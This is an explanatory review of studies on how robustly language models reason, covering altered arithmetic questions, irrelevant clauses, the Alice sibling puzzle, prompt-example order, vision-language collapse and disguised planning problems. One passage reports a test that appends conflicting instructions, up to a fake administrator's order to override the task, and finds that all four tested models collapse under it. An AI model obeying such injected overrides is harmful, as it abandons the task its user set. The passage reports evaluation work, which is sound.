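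In five pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions, the two models' published results on the new names and numbers are identical to the decimal, and so are the spreads. In two of those pairs, the scores on the original questions differ by 13 points or more. At least one row in each pair is probably a copying error, so the table above leaves out all ten models.

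Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized from these results that current language models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

### Were the drops real?

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, argues that Apple's significance test treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, even though it came from a small sample. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, averaged 82.1% on the new versions. If it had exactly that chance of solving any question, it would score between about 75 and 90 on a random set of 100 in 95% of cases. Its score of 88 on the original questions is within that range.

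By the same arithmetic, chance could account for another of the paper's findings, the gap of about 15 points between Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores on the 50 versions of the test. If each answer independently had an 82.1% chance of being correct, the scores would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, close to the 3.4 in Apple's results. A 15-point gap between the best and worst of 50 such scores is not unusual.

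Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results would not be significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. They replied that a pupil who understands a problem will solve it whatever the characters' names are, and one who doesn't will fail every time, so reasoning should not be modelled as a coin flip. The models they examined did sometimes miss a renamed copy of a question they had answered correctly. This is a fair defence of the claim that the models were inconsistent, but it doesn't support the claim that they did worse on new questions than on old ones, which is the one that bears on memorisation.

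Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main test on 20 of the 25 models, all open-weight, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They left out OpenAI's four. Their method deals with a problem that simple averages hide. The 5,000 altered questions look like a mountain of evidence, but they come from only 100 templates, and 50 copies of a hard problem are all likely to be hard. A mixed model allows for this by giving every question its own level of difficulty:

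log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · V + u_q

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for an altered copy. The random effect u_q adjusts for how easy or hard question q is in all its versions. With this adjustment, b is the change in a model's odds of success that comes from altering the question. The researchers repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the 100 templates to see how much b depended on which questions were in the test.

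The change was statistically significant in 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests, so the effect is probably real in some of them. The other 12 may also have been affected, since a test with 100 original questions could easily miss a loss of a few points. But the finding became known as a consistent decline across language models, and these data don't support that claim.

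Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers. They measured each question's load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

A question containing 44 and 58 has a load of 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4, and every extra digit adds about 1. Adding this load to the mixed model made the effect of altering the question no longer significant for four of the eight remaining language models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed the shift towards three-digit answers but judged it harmless, because one of the models they checked, Gemma2-9b-it, got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on the original questions and 98.3% on the altered ones. But small errors add up over a problem with several steps, and weaker models are likely to make more of them.

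The eight models didn't all fail in the same way. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the demonstrations in four new formats and tested the models again. Phi-2 still did worse on altered questions when it answered in ordinary sentences, but not when it wrote a short Python program and the computer did the calculations, which suggests that its arithmetic was weak. Gemma-2b recovered when the demonstrations listed all the quantities under a heading before solving anything, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than repetition of learned patterns.

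The evidence therefore supports only a much weaker claim about altered numbers. Several small open-weight models from 2024 did worse on new versions of old questions, some of them because they were bad at arithmetic. GPT-4o's score barely changed, even in Apple's own results.

### The five small kiwis

None of this applies to the last column of the table, which shows results for problems with irrelevant clauses added. Długosz and colleagues left those problems out of their study, and the losses are far too large to be explained by sampling variation. Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%. This is the drop of "up to 65%" for which the paper is best known, and it means 65 percentage points. Relative to the model's original score, the drop is more than three quarters.

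The best-known example is about a boy named Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, although five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many does he have? Sunday's harvest is 2 × 44 = 88, and

44 + 58 + 88 = 190

The five small kiwis still count toward the total, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted them from Sunday's 88, got 83, and answered 185.

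Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of the same question as examples, without the irrelevant clause, so that only the numbers and the clause were new. The clause still misled most of the models they tried, though a few otherwise weaker ones improved a lot. The researchers took this as their best evidence that models turn phrases into operations without understanding them, such as subtracting when some items are described as different or multiplying when a discount is mentioned.

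Textbook problems rarely mention a fact for no reason, so a solver might reasonably guess that the small kiwis should be left out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 test of this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its set of irrelevant clauses, so the experimenters had Opus 4.6 write new ones modelled on the published examples, and ended up with 945 usable questions. On these, the models' scores fell about as far as in Apple's study. GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses into truly irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant, and judged only 117 (12%) truly irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, a drop indistinguishable from zero.

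Some of the rejected clauses were plainly unfair. One added that three of a basketball player's three-point baskets later turned out to be worth two points, which should change his total. A clause that passed mentioned a discount on orders of 50 or more when the customer was buying fewer.

This is good evidence that the original result overstated the problem, but the filter has a weakness because a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous. If language models share a tendency to treat irrelevant facts as meaningful, GPT-5.5 would tend to label as ambiguous the same clauses that were likely to mislead another model. The filter would then remove real failures along with unfair questions. The scores also held up with a second AI judge, which kept 36% of the clauses and often disagreed with the first about individual ones. This is somewhat reassuring. None of these experimenters gave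 the questions to people, so nobody knows how many twelve-year-olds would make the same mistakes.

Ambiguity also doesn't explain every failure in Apple's study. In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a $19 ream of paper, and the task is to find what he should pay *now*, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $162 + $110 + $19 = $291. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off the total and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier. The filtered results suggest that by early 2026 leading models seldom made this kind of mistake when a clause was clearly irrelevant.

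### Alice's brother

If averages over 100 questions are hard to interpret, researchers can instead ask a single question many times. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) did this in *Alice in Wonderland*, using a problem about a girl named Alice who has some brothers and M sisters. The question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. His sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is always M + 1, regardless of the number of brothers. The main experiment used four versions of the problem.

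| Version | Alice's sisters | Alice's brothers | Sisters her brother has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

GPT-4 answered each version 60 times for each style of prompt. It was right almost every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3, although the two questions have nearly identical wording. Alice has "4 brothers" and "1 sister" in one and "4 sisters" and "1 brother" in the other, with the numbers in the same order. The gap remained when the prompt asked for careful step-by-step thinking.

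A swing from near 0 to near 100% is clearly real even without a mixed model to test it, but averaging the results hid it. Over all four versions, GPT-4 got 48% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%, which looks like steady, middling ability. Most other models of the time stayed below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer. Wrong answers could sound very confident. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces an answer to version 3 in which a model argues that the brother must have as many sisters as Alice does, adds that it has double-checked its logic, and answers 4.

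The researchers then looked for a simpler explanation. Perhaps the models had trouble with family relationships, or with adding small numbers. They kept the opening about Alice and changed only the final question, adjusting the numbers so that the correct answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2:

- How many siblings does Alice have? This requires adding her brothers and sisters.
- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? This requires seeing that the two girls share their brothers.
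- How many girls are there in total? This requires counting Alice as a girl and adding her to her sisters, which is the same M + 1.

The models did well on these control problems, and the swings mostly disappeared, so they could evidently do the separate steps. But they were unreliable at combining the steps from the brother's point of view. GPT-4 managed even that on version 4, usually with sound reasoning, so it is hard to say that it simply lacked the skill.

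The study has the opposite weakness to Apple's. Sixty attempts per question leave no doubt about the results for these four questions, but all four are versions of one problem, so a pattern in them might not hold for other problems. Nezhurina and colleagues call this lack of diversity a key limitation, but the journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), reports similar swings in several related puzzles.

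Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the Alice problem became public in May 2024, solved all four versions almost perfectly. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but much worse on an unpublished variant that featured both children, although the logic was much the same. The researchers suspected contamination, meaning that Claude's training data had included the published problem. To show that contamination could have this effect, they fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its scores rose sharply from near zero on the original and the Bob version, but stayed poor on the variant with both children. The similar results suggest that contamination affected Claude too, though only Anthropic could confirm what its training data contained.

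The newer tests focus on reasoning models, which companies train to write out many intermediate steps before answering. Nezhurina and colleagues replaced the siblings with male and female friends to avoid reusing the published problem, and wrote six versions. The table compares average scores on these versions with scores on the 2024 AIME, the American school competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Alice's friends |
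|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

These models beat ordinary language models by a wide margin, as even the largest of those averaged below 20% over this and two harder puzzles. But they still swung from version to version, and a good competition score was no guarantee of a good score on a far easier question. (The 0.3% is strange, because a smaller model of the same family, with 7 billion parameters, scored 10.7%. Something other than reasoning ability may be behind it.)

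OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did better, both averaging above 70% over the three puzzles and varying only a little between versions of each puzzle, although Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out contamination. *OpenThoughts* (2025) also reports strong swings in performance among open models trained on a larger model's written reasoning, and a sizeable gap between open reasoning models and the leading commercial ones. All of these systems are from 2025 or earlier, and the results don't extend to their successors.

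### Turning up the pressure

The studies so far changed a question in one way at a time and mostly at one strength. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied seven families of change, each at five levels, to the 100 GSM8K questions that Apple had used. A language model wrote the altered questions. Automatic checks, some of them also run by language models, then removed those whose meaning had changed by accident, leaving 4,473 of 5,673.

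Six of the families should not change the answer. They reword the problem, add typing errors, rearrange its layout, insert irrelevant sentences, pad it with background, or append instructions that conflict with the task. These instructions range from a gentle suggestion (level 1) to a fake administrator's order to override the task (level 5). The seventh family makes the question unanswerable, so the right response is to point this out.

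Golsefid also sets an exact threshold for a collapse. The Collapse Point is the lowest level k at which a model's accuracy drops below 80% of its own accuracy on the unaltered questions:

CP = min { k : acc(Lₖ) < 0.80 × acc(L₀) }

OpenAI's o4-mini got 98% of the unaltered questions right, so its threshold is 78.4%. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini got 72.3%, so its threshold is about 58%. Because each threshold is based on the model's own score, a weak model doesn't count as fragile just because it is weak. A dash in the table means accuracy never fell below the threshold.

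| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered questions | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | – | – | – | – |
| Typing errors | – | – | – | 2 |
| Layout | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Extra background | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

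The two stronger models stayed accurate when only the problem's appearance or surrounding text changed. Even the weaker two stayed accurate when only the wording or layout changed. Slightly older models were much less robust. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions fell from 90% to 70% when letters were swapped, even though it worked step by step.

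GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences, even though Golsefid's checks had already removed sentences that might affect the answer. Phi-4-mini's accuracy did not, though its baseline was much lower. So ambiguous wording, the issue in the argument about the kiwis, can't fully explain a weaker model's failures, even if it accounts for most of the failures that remained in the leading models by 2026.

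All four models collapsed when given conflicting instructions, though the stronger two did so only when the instructions were most forceful. How much of this is a failure of reasoning is debatable, because the problem and the order to override it are in the same prompt, and a model that obeys the order may be following instructions as it learned to do. Whatever the cause, the test shows that such text can stop a model from solving a problem it is able to solve, which is a practical danger.

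The five levels of unanswerable questions are different kinds of question and don't get steadily harder. Depending on the model, 92% to 95% of responses recognised that essential information was missing, and 78% to 90% spotted fabricated evidence. Recognition was lower and varied more between models for facts that nobody could know yet (36% to 74%) and for things that don't exist (33% to 67%). It was lowest overall for impossible premises, such as a girl eating 12 of her 8 apples (a made-up example). Phi-4-mini scored 47% on these, but the other three models scored only 7% or 8%, and usually did the arithmetic and gave a number.

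Golsefid's prompt may have encouraged that, since it required every model to return a final numerical answer. But the same instruction didn't stop the models from pointing out missing information. This may be because a missing number prevents the calculation, while an impossible premise doesn't. The scores are less certain than those for the other families because they rest on fewer than 80 questions per kind and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested.

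The four models Golsefid tested came out in 2024 and 2025, and the newer evidence comes from other kinds of problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% on disguised competition mathematics problems. But in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.8% on riddles and only 30.1% on altered versions that no longer contained a trick. Like the problems with impossible premises, the altered riddles still looked solvable in the usual way. Neither test included the models released in autumn 2026.

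## Changing the examples and layout in a prompt

The arithmetic studies mostly changed the question. Researchers can also leave the question alone and change what comes before it, which is often a set of demonstrations. This prompt has three:

```
The soup arrived cold → bar
We had a lovely evening → foo
The waiter forgot our order → bar
The pudding was superb →
```

A good model continues with "foo". It must have learned from the examples that "foo" marks praise and "bar" marks a complaint, since the prompt doesn't define either label. This is the simplest form of in-context learning. With the labels "positive" and "negative", a right answer would be weaker evidence of learning from the examples, because a model trained on millions of reviews could label the pudding correctly without them. Examples may therefore teach a model something new or only prompt it to perform a task it learned in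 training. This difference should affect what goes wrong when the examples change.

### Early findings

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 possible orders of four labelled snippets from film reviews on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. A model scored over 85% with some orders and about 50% with others, which is what guessing between two labels would give. No order was good in general. With one order, the largest GPT-2 scored 88.7% and the next size down scored 51.6%.

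Across different orders of the examples in the prompt, the scores of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 points on separating subjective sentences from objective ones. With most of the bad orders, a model gave nearly every review the same label. Correcting for that bias raised accuracy a lot, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

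In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompt examples with random ones. Accuracy barely fell in any of the twelve models they tested, including GPT-3. This suggests the models weren't working out the rule from the examples, since random labels follow no rule. The examples still showed what kind of text to expect, which labels were possible and how to lay out an answer, and that was apparently enough for the models to recognize a familiar task such as judging sentiment. The finding depends on labels with a familiar meaning, though, and random labels would make the foo and bar prompt unanswerable.

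In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's layout, such as its spacing, capital letters and the separators between fields, shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. That was the largest gap they found, so it is a poor guide to the usual one. All the models in these three studies are now more than three years old.

### One wrong example, and many correct ones

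In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied models that couldn't fall back on a familiar task. They chose two tasks on which models do no better than chance without examples. In one, the model must work out which arithmetic operation the examples use. In the other, it must learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". The researchers then corrupted a single example, so that seven examples might fit addition while the eighth fitted only multiplication.

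Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. When the corruption turned a right answer on the arithmetic task into a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Jiao and colleagues detected both rules in the models' middle layers, but a clear preference for one formed only in the last layers. The models evidently represented the majority rule but gave a single exception too much weight.

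Wrong labels did little harm in the random-label experiments, but the tasks there were different. A model already able to judge sentiment can ignore a wrong label, but it has to rely on the labels when only the examples define the task.

Correct examples can also hurt a model's performance. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labelled film-review sentences as examples. They edited some of the sentences and changed the label wherever the meaning changed, so every example was still correct. For instance, "I can say that this film is wonderful" (positive) might become "I can't say that this film is wonderful" (negative). The models had to classify ordinary sentences.

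| Examples edited, out of 32 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 94.7% | 88.2% | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 96.9% | 94.9% | 88.6% | 66.0% |

Editing half the examples lowered accuracy by less than two points. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near 89% with only four ordinary examples among 28 edited ones, then dropped steeply once none were left. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of negations leads a model to treat reversal as part of the rule and to apply it where it doesn't belong. Their control supports this: when they replaced examples with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, accuracy dropped only mildly, so a disrupted prompt alone can't account for the losses.

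Newer and bigger models mostly avoided the problem. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, both from 2026, were almost unaffected on film reviews. They stayed within about 2% of their usual scores on logic puzzles whose examples contained distracting facts and shuffled premises.

### Order and number of examples in newer models

Most people who write prompts would expect the choice of examples to matter more than their order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested this with a grid. For each model and task they took 10 sets of examples and put each set into 10 orders, which gave 100 accuracy scores. If a(i, j) is the accuracy with set i in order j, then

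order sensitivity = average over sets i of the standard deviation of a(i, 1), …, a(i, 10)

selection sensitivity = average over orders j of the standard deviation of a(1, j), …, a(10, j)

Averaged over all models and tasks, order sensitivity was 1.97 percentage points and selection sensitivity was 2.25. Order therefore matters nearly as much as selection, but neither matters very much. Two points is about ten questions on a 500-question test, and is far smaller than the 35-point gaps of 2021. On arithmetic and mathematics problems, which need a written solution, selection mattered more than order by a clearer margin. Li and colleagues also found that the best of 128 orders on one set of questions did nearly as well as possible on new questions of the same kind, but lost its advantage on a different dataset. Their models had between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters, except for GPT-5 nano, a small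 version of GPT-5. GPT-5 nano was one of only two models for which order mattered more than selection.

Those prompts held at most 28 examples. Newer models accept much longer prompts, and earlier work on simple classification had found that order matters less with more examples. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the same examples into five random orders and measured the spread in accuracy. The spread stayed low on classification, but it grew with the number of examples on reasoning tasks about mathematics and detective stories, where the examples included worked solutions.

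Testing five orders gives only a rough estimate of how much results vary. Length may also contribute, because one worked geometry solution can be 30 times as long as one labelled banking query. But Chung and colleagues also found that choosing the examples most similar to the question helped models classify banking queries and hurt them on the reasoning tasks, which suggests that content matters too. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, so a similar example may demonstrate the wrong method.

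More worked examples helped reasoning models. Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, but it scored only 65.8% with 128 examples when its written reasoning was switched off. Models not trained to reason gave unstable results, and even Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, sometimes did worse as examples were added.

### Vision-language models that get worse with examples

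The steepest losses come from models that take images as well as text. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, asked models to sort small photographs into four categories. Qwen2-VL-2B got 94% right with no examples, 43% with one correctly labelled example, 61% with two, and 38% with 64. The model always gave valid labels, so formatting can't explain the drop. Prompt length can't explain it either, since most of the drop came with the first example.

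A model might keep its accuracy simply by ignoring the examples. To find out, Rostami ran each test twice, once with the categories' real names and once with arbitrary labels such as "alpha". A model can use real names without learning anything from the prompt, but with arbitrary labels it can beat the 25% expected from guessing only by learning from the examples. This gives two separate measures:

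robustness = accuracy on real names with the most examples − accuracy on real names with none

learning = accuracy on arbitrary labels with the most examples − accuracy on arbitrary labels with none

| Model | Most examples | Real names | Robustness | Arbitrary labels | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 16 | 94% → 44% | −50 | 28% → 35% | +7 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 8 | 80% → 73% | −7 | 28% → 31% | +3 |
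| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16 | 96% → 79% | −17 | 32% → 80% | +48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 96% → 96% | 0 | 24% → 61% | +37 |

SmolVLM-2B looks dependable on real names, but it learned almost nothing from the examples. Qwen2-VL-7B learned the arbitrary labels well but still lost 17 points on the real ones. Rostami counts it as immune to the collapse, which again shows how loosely researchers use that word.

He also tested four commercial models, and three were robust. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 88% to 12% when given a few examples and then partly recovered, though it did learn the arbitrary labels. This drop comes from a single run of at most 40 questions. It is also odd for a score to be so far below chance, and when small open models scored that low, much of their output was no longer a valid label. Sonnet's result needs to be replicated before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

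Rostami traced the clean failures to the layers of Qwen2-VL-2B that combine images with text. When he trained a small add-on for those layers, accuracy on arbitrary labels for simple shapes rose from 39% to 91%. An add-on of about the same size in the last layers, which produce the answer, didn't help. The model could recognise the images and name them, but it couldn't connect an example's image to its label.

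### How a model reads its examples

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced this process through three text models with three to four billion parameters, using prompts much like the one about the pudding. Their account concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, has 1,152 of them. The foo and bar prompt passes through roughly these steps:

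1. About 20 "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the type of each sentence onto the label after it. The first "bar" now carries both its own identity and the information that it followed a complaint.
2. At the final arrow, two heads work out the type of the new sentence, which is praise.
3. About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers look for labels that followed the same type of sentence, and copy what they find. Here that is "foo".
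4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against whichever label came last. Here that is "bar".

The readers respond to a signal that some label in the prompt has occurred twice, as "bar" has here. Without that signal, they mostly attend to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful. Qwen3-4B retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per label, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Gao and Gao think this behavior is useful because worked examples are rare in ordinary writing, and copying labels by default would mostly produce mistakes.

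To test each part, they removed heads by fixing their output at its average value, and measured the change in the model's margin:

margin = ln P(correct label) − ln P(other label)

Removing 20 readers cut the margin by 0.74, which roughly halves the odds in favour of the correct label, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39, which multiplies the odds by four, but it also made the model favour whichever label it had seen last. The readers are biased towards recent examples, and the brakes counteract that bias.

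Shuffling 12 examples left Qwen3-4B's average margin unchanged, but on half the prompts the margin moved by more than 1, which changes the odds by a factor of more than 2.7. An average can hide order effects this large, as it did with the swings between versions of the problem about Alice's brother.

The same experiments put numbers on the question of teaching versus calling up. Gao and Gao used meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then swapped them, so that every sentence about an animal carried the label "food". If N is the margin with the natural labels and S the margin with the swapped ones, where the correct answer is always the one that fits the examples, then

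pull of the examples = (N + S) / 2

pull of the words' meaning = (N − S) / 2

For Qwen3-4B, N was 5.40 and S was 0.35, so the examples contributed 2.9 and the meaning of the words contributed 2.5. These contributions nearly cancel when the labels are swapped. With random labels, the examples would mostly cancel one another and the meaning of the words would determine the answer, which would explain why random labels did so little harm in 2022. The two contributions were about equal in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the examples contributed clearly more than the meaning, 3.9 to 2.9. Larger models therefore seem to rely more on the prompt itself.

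With invented labels, these models could attach a new name to a distinction they already represented, such as praise versus complaint, but they never learned to sort words by their third letter, however many examples they saw. In-context learning of this kind is closer to looking something up than to working out a rule. However, Gao and Gao studied only short sentences with two labels and at most 12 examples in the main experiments, and their models answered without reasoning first. A reasoning model can propose a rule in writing and check it against the examples, which this circuit cannot do.

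### Typing errors, padding and strict marking

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested changes that carry no information by applying dozens of small edits to well-known benchmarks. People and a language model checked the edited questions and found that 99.8% kept everything needed to answer. The table shows the average number of points each model lost across six multiple-choice tests under the most damaging edit of each kind.

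| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Stray marks around the prompt | Added personas or explanations | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by about 21% when quotation marks, spaces or blank lines surrounded the prompt. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by about 2%. Each figure comes from the worst edit in its group, so a typical edit would do less harm. Step-by-step reasoning made Opus more accurate but hardly more robust, as its average loss under the worst word-level edits only fell from 2.8 points to 2.4.

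A single edit also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Two models with almost equal scores can swap places over a handful of questions, so a change in ranking doesn't necessarily reflect a large change in scores. But a buyer can learn very little from a lead of a point or two on a leaderboard.

Some of this fragility may come from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flaw or Artifact?* that many studies score models without assessing their full answers. On multiple-choice tests, the software often just compares the probabilities that the model gives to each option. On open questions, it may search for an exact string and mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently.

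The researchers put questions to seven models in 12 wordings and marked the answers both by the probability method and by having a second language model judge whether they were correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's scores ranged from 25% to 90% under the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models across pairs of wordings also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the language model's.

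That is strong evidence against a lot of older work on wording, and strict marking may also account for part of the 76-point gap from 2024. It is weaker evidence against *Brittlebench*, because the two studies largely agree where they overlap. Hua and colleagues tested rewording, which in *Brittlebench* did almost no harm to any model in the table except GPT-5. They didn't test changes to demonstrations or typing errors, which did the most consistent damage in *Brittlebench*. The 21-point loss from stray marks most needs a second marking, since the same model lost nothing from rewording.

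A model's average score can also stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 300 questions in all 12 wordings. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, at least one wording changed the result, even though the models ran without randomness. On the hardest science questions, the share that changed was 48%. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the total scores barely changed.

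Romanou and colleagues measure this directly. Let Y be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The variation in Y splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) is the variation between questions, because some are harder than others. V(prompt) is the variation between different versions of the same question. V(prompt) made up about half of the total variation in most of the open-weight models and a little over a quarter in the commercial ones. Each prompt ran only once, so these shares include any randomness in the models' answers. A steady average can reassure someone comparing two models, but someone asking a single question can't rely on it, because the answer to that question may depend on the wording.

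### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these experiments used small models. The studies of the circuit and of the corrupted example used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the main vision study used models with at most 11 billion. Researchers need open weights to look inside a model or remove its attention heads, and small models need little enough computing power to run thousands of times. However, Qiu and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, Chung and colleagues tested the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and Romanou and colleagues tested two larger commercial models.

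Larger size helped in some comparisons, most clearly with the negated film reviews, but not in all. Typing errors lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, about as much as those of open models that are probably much smaller, although GPT-5 ran with almost all its reasoning switched off. None of the experiments included a frontier model from the second half of 2026.

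## Familiar problems in disguised wording

Researchers can also replace a question's vocabulary, which typing errors and stray marks don't change, and keep its logic. The model then has to solve a familiar problem without the familiar words.

### Stacking blocks under other names

Automated planning is the branch of AI concerned with finding a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. One of its standard exercises is Blocksworld, in which a hand builds towers from blocks on a table. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can pick up only a block with nothing on top. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, includes Blocksworld problems and disguised copies, called Mystery Blocksworld, in which misleading words or random strings replace the usual names. The idea comes from Drew McDermott, who disguised a problem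 in a 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs didn't depend on any particular subject.

Suppose block B is on block C, and the goal is to have C on B. This plan works in both vocabularies:

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack B from C | Feast B from C |
| 2 | Put down B | Succumb B |
| 3 | Pick up C | Attack C |
| 4 | Stack C on B | Overcome C from B |

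The disguised prompt states every rule in the new words. Attacking an object, for example, requires "province" (nothing is on it), "planet" (it is on the table) and "harmony" (the hand is empty). A conventional planning program handles both versions identically because its search doesn't depend on the names.

Early language models did not. The table gives the share of 600 problems that each model solved without a demonstration. The problems had three to five blocks and needed 2 to 16 steps.

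| Model | Usual names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 35.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 54.8% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-mini (2024) | 56.6% | 19.1% | – |
| o1-preview (2024) | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

GPT-4's result on random strings comes from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), and the other figures come from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). OpenAI's o1 models were the first reasoning models in the test and the first models to solve more than a few of the disguised problems. o1-preview's score dropped further, to 37.3%, with random strings, but those problems also came in a more formal prompt, which may have contributed to the drop.

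Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a key that translated every disguised term back into blocks and hands. Language models translate well, and GPT-4 could solve 35% of the plain problems, so the key should have closed most of the gap, but GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems with it. The strange words were therefore only part of the difficulty, and GPT-4 also struggled to combine two things it could do separately, much as models did with the problem about Alice's brother.

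The loss can also be gradual. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the names in the same 40 problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. It always attempted a plan, and the extra failures came from malformed or impossible actions. It probably kept more of its score than the models in the table because the problems were shorter. They came from a pool in which at least half the problems needed no more than four moves.

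### Planning with newer models

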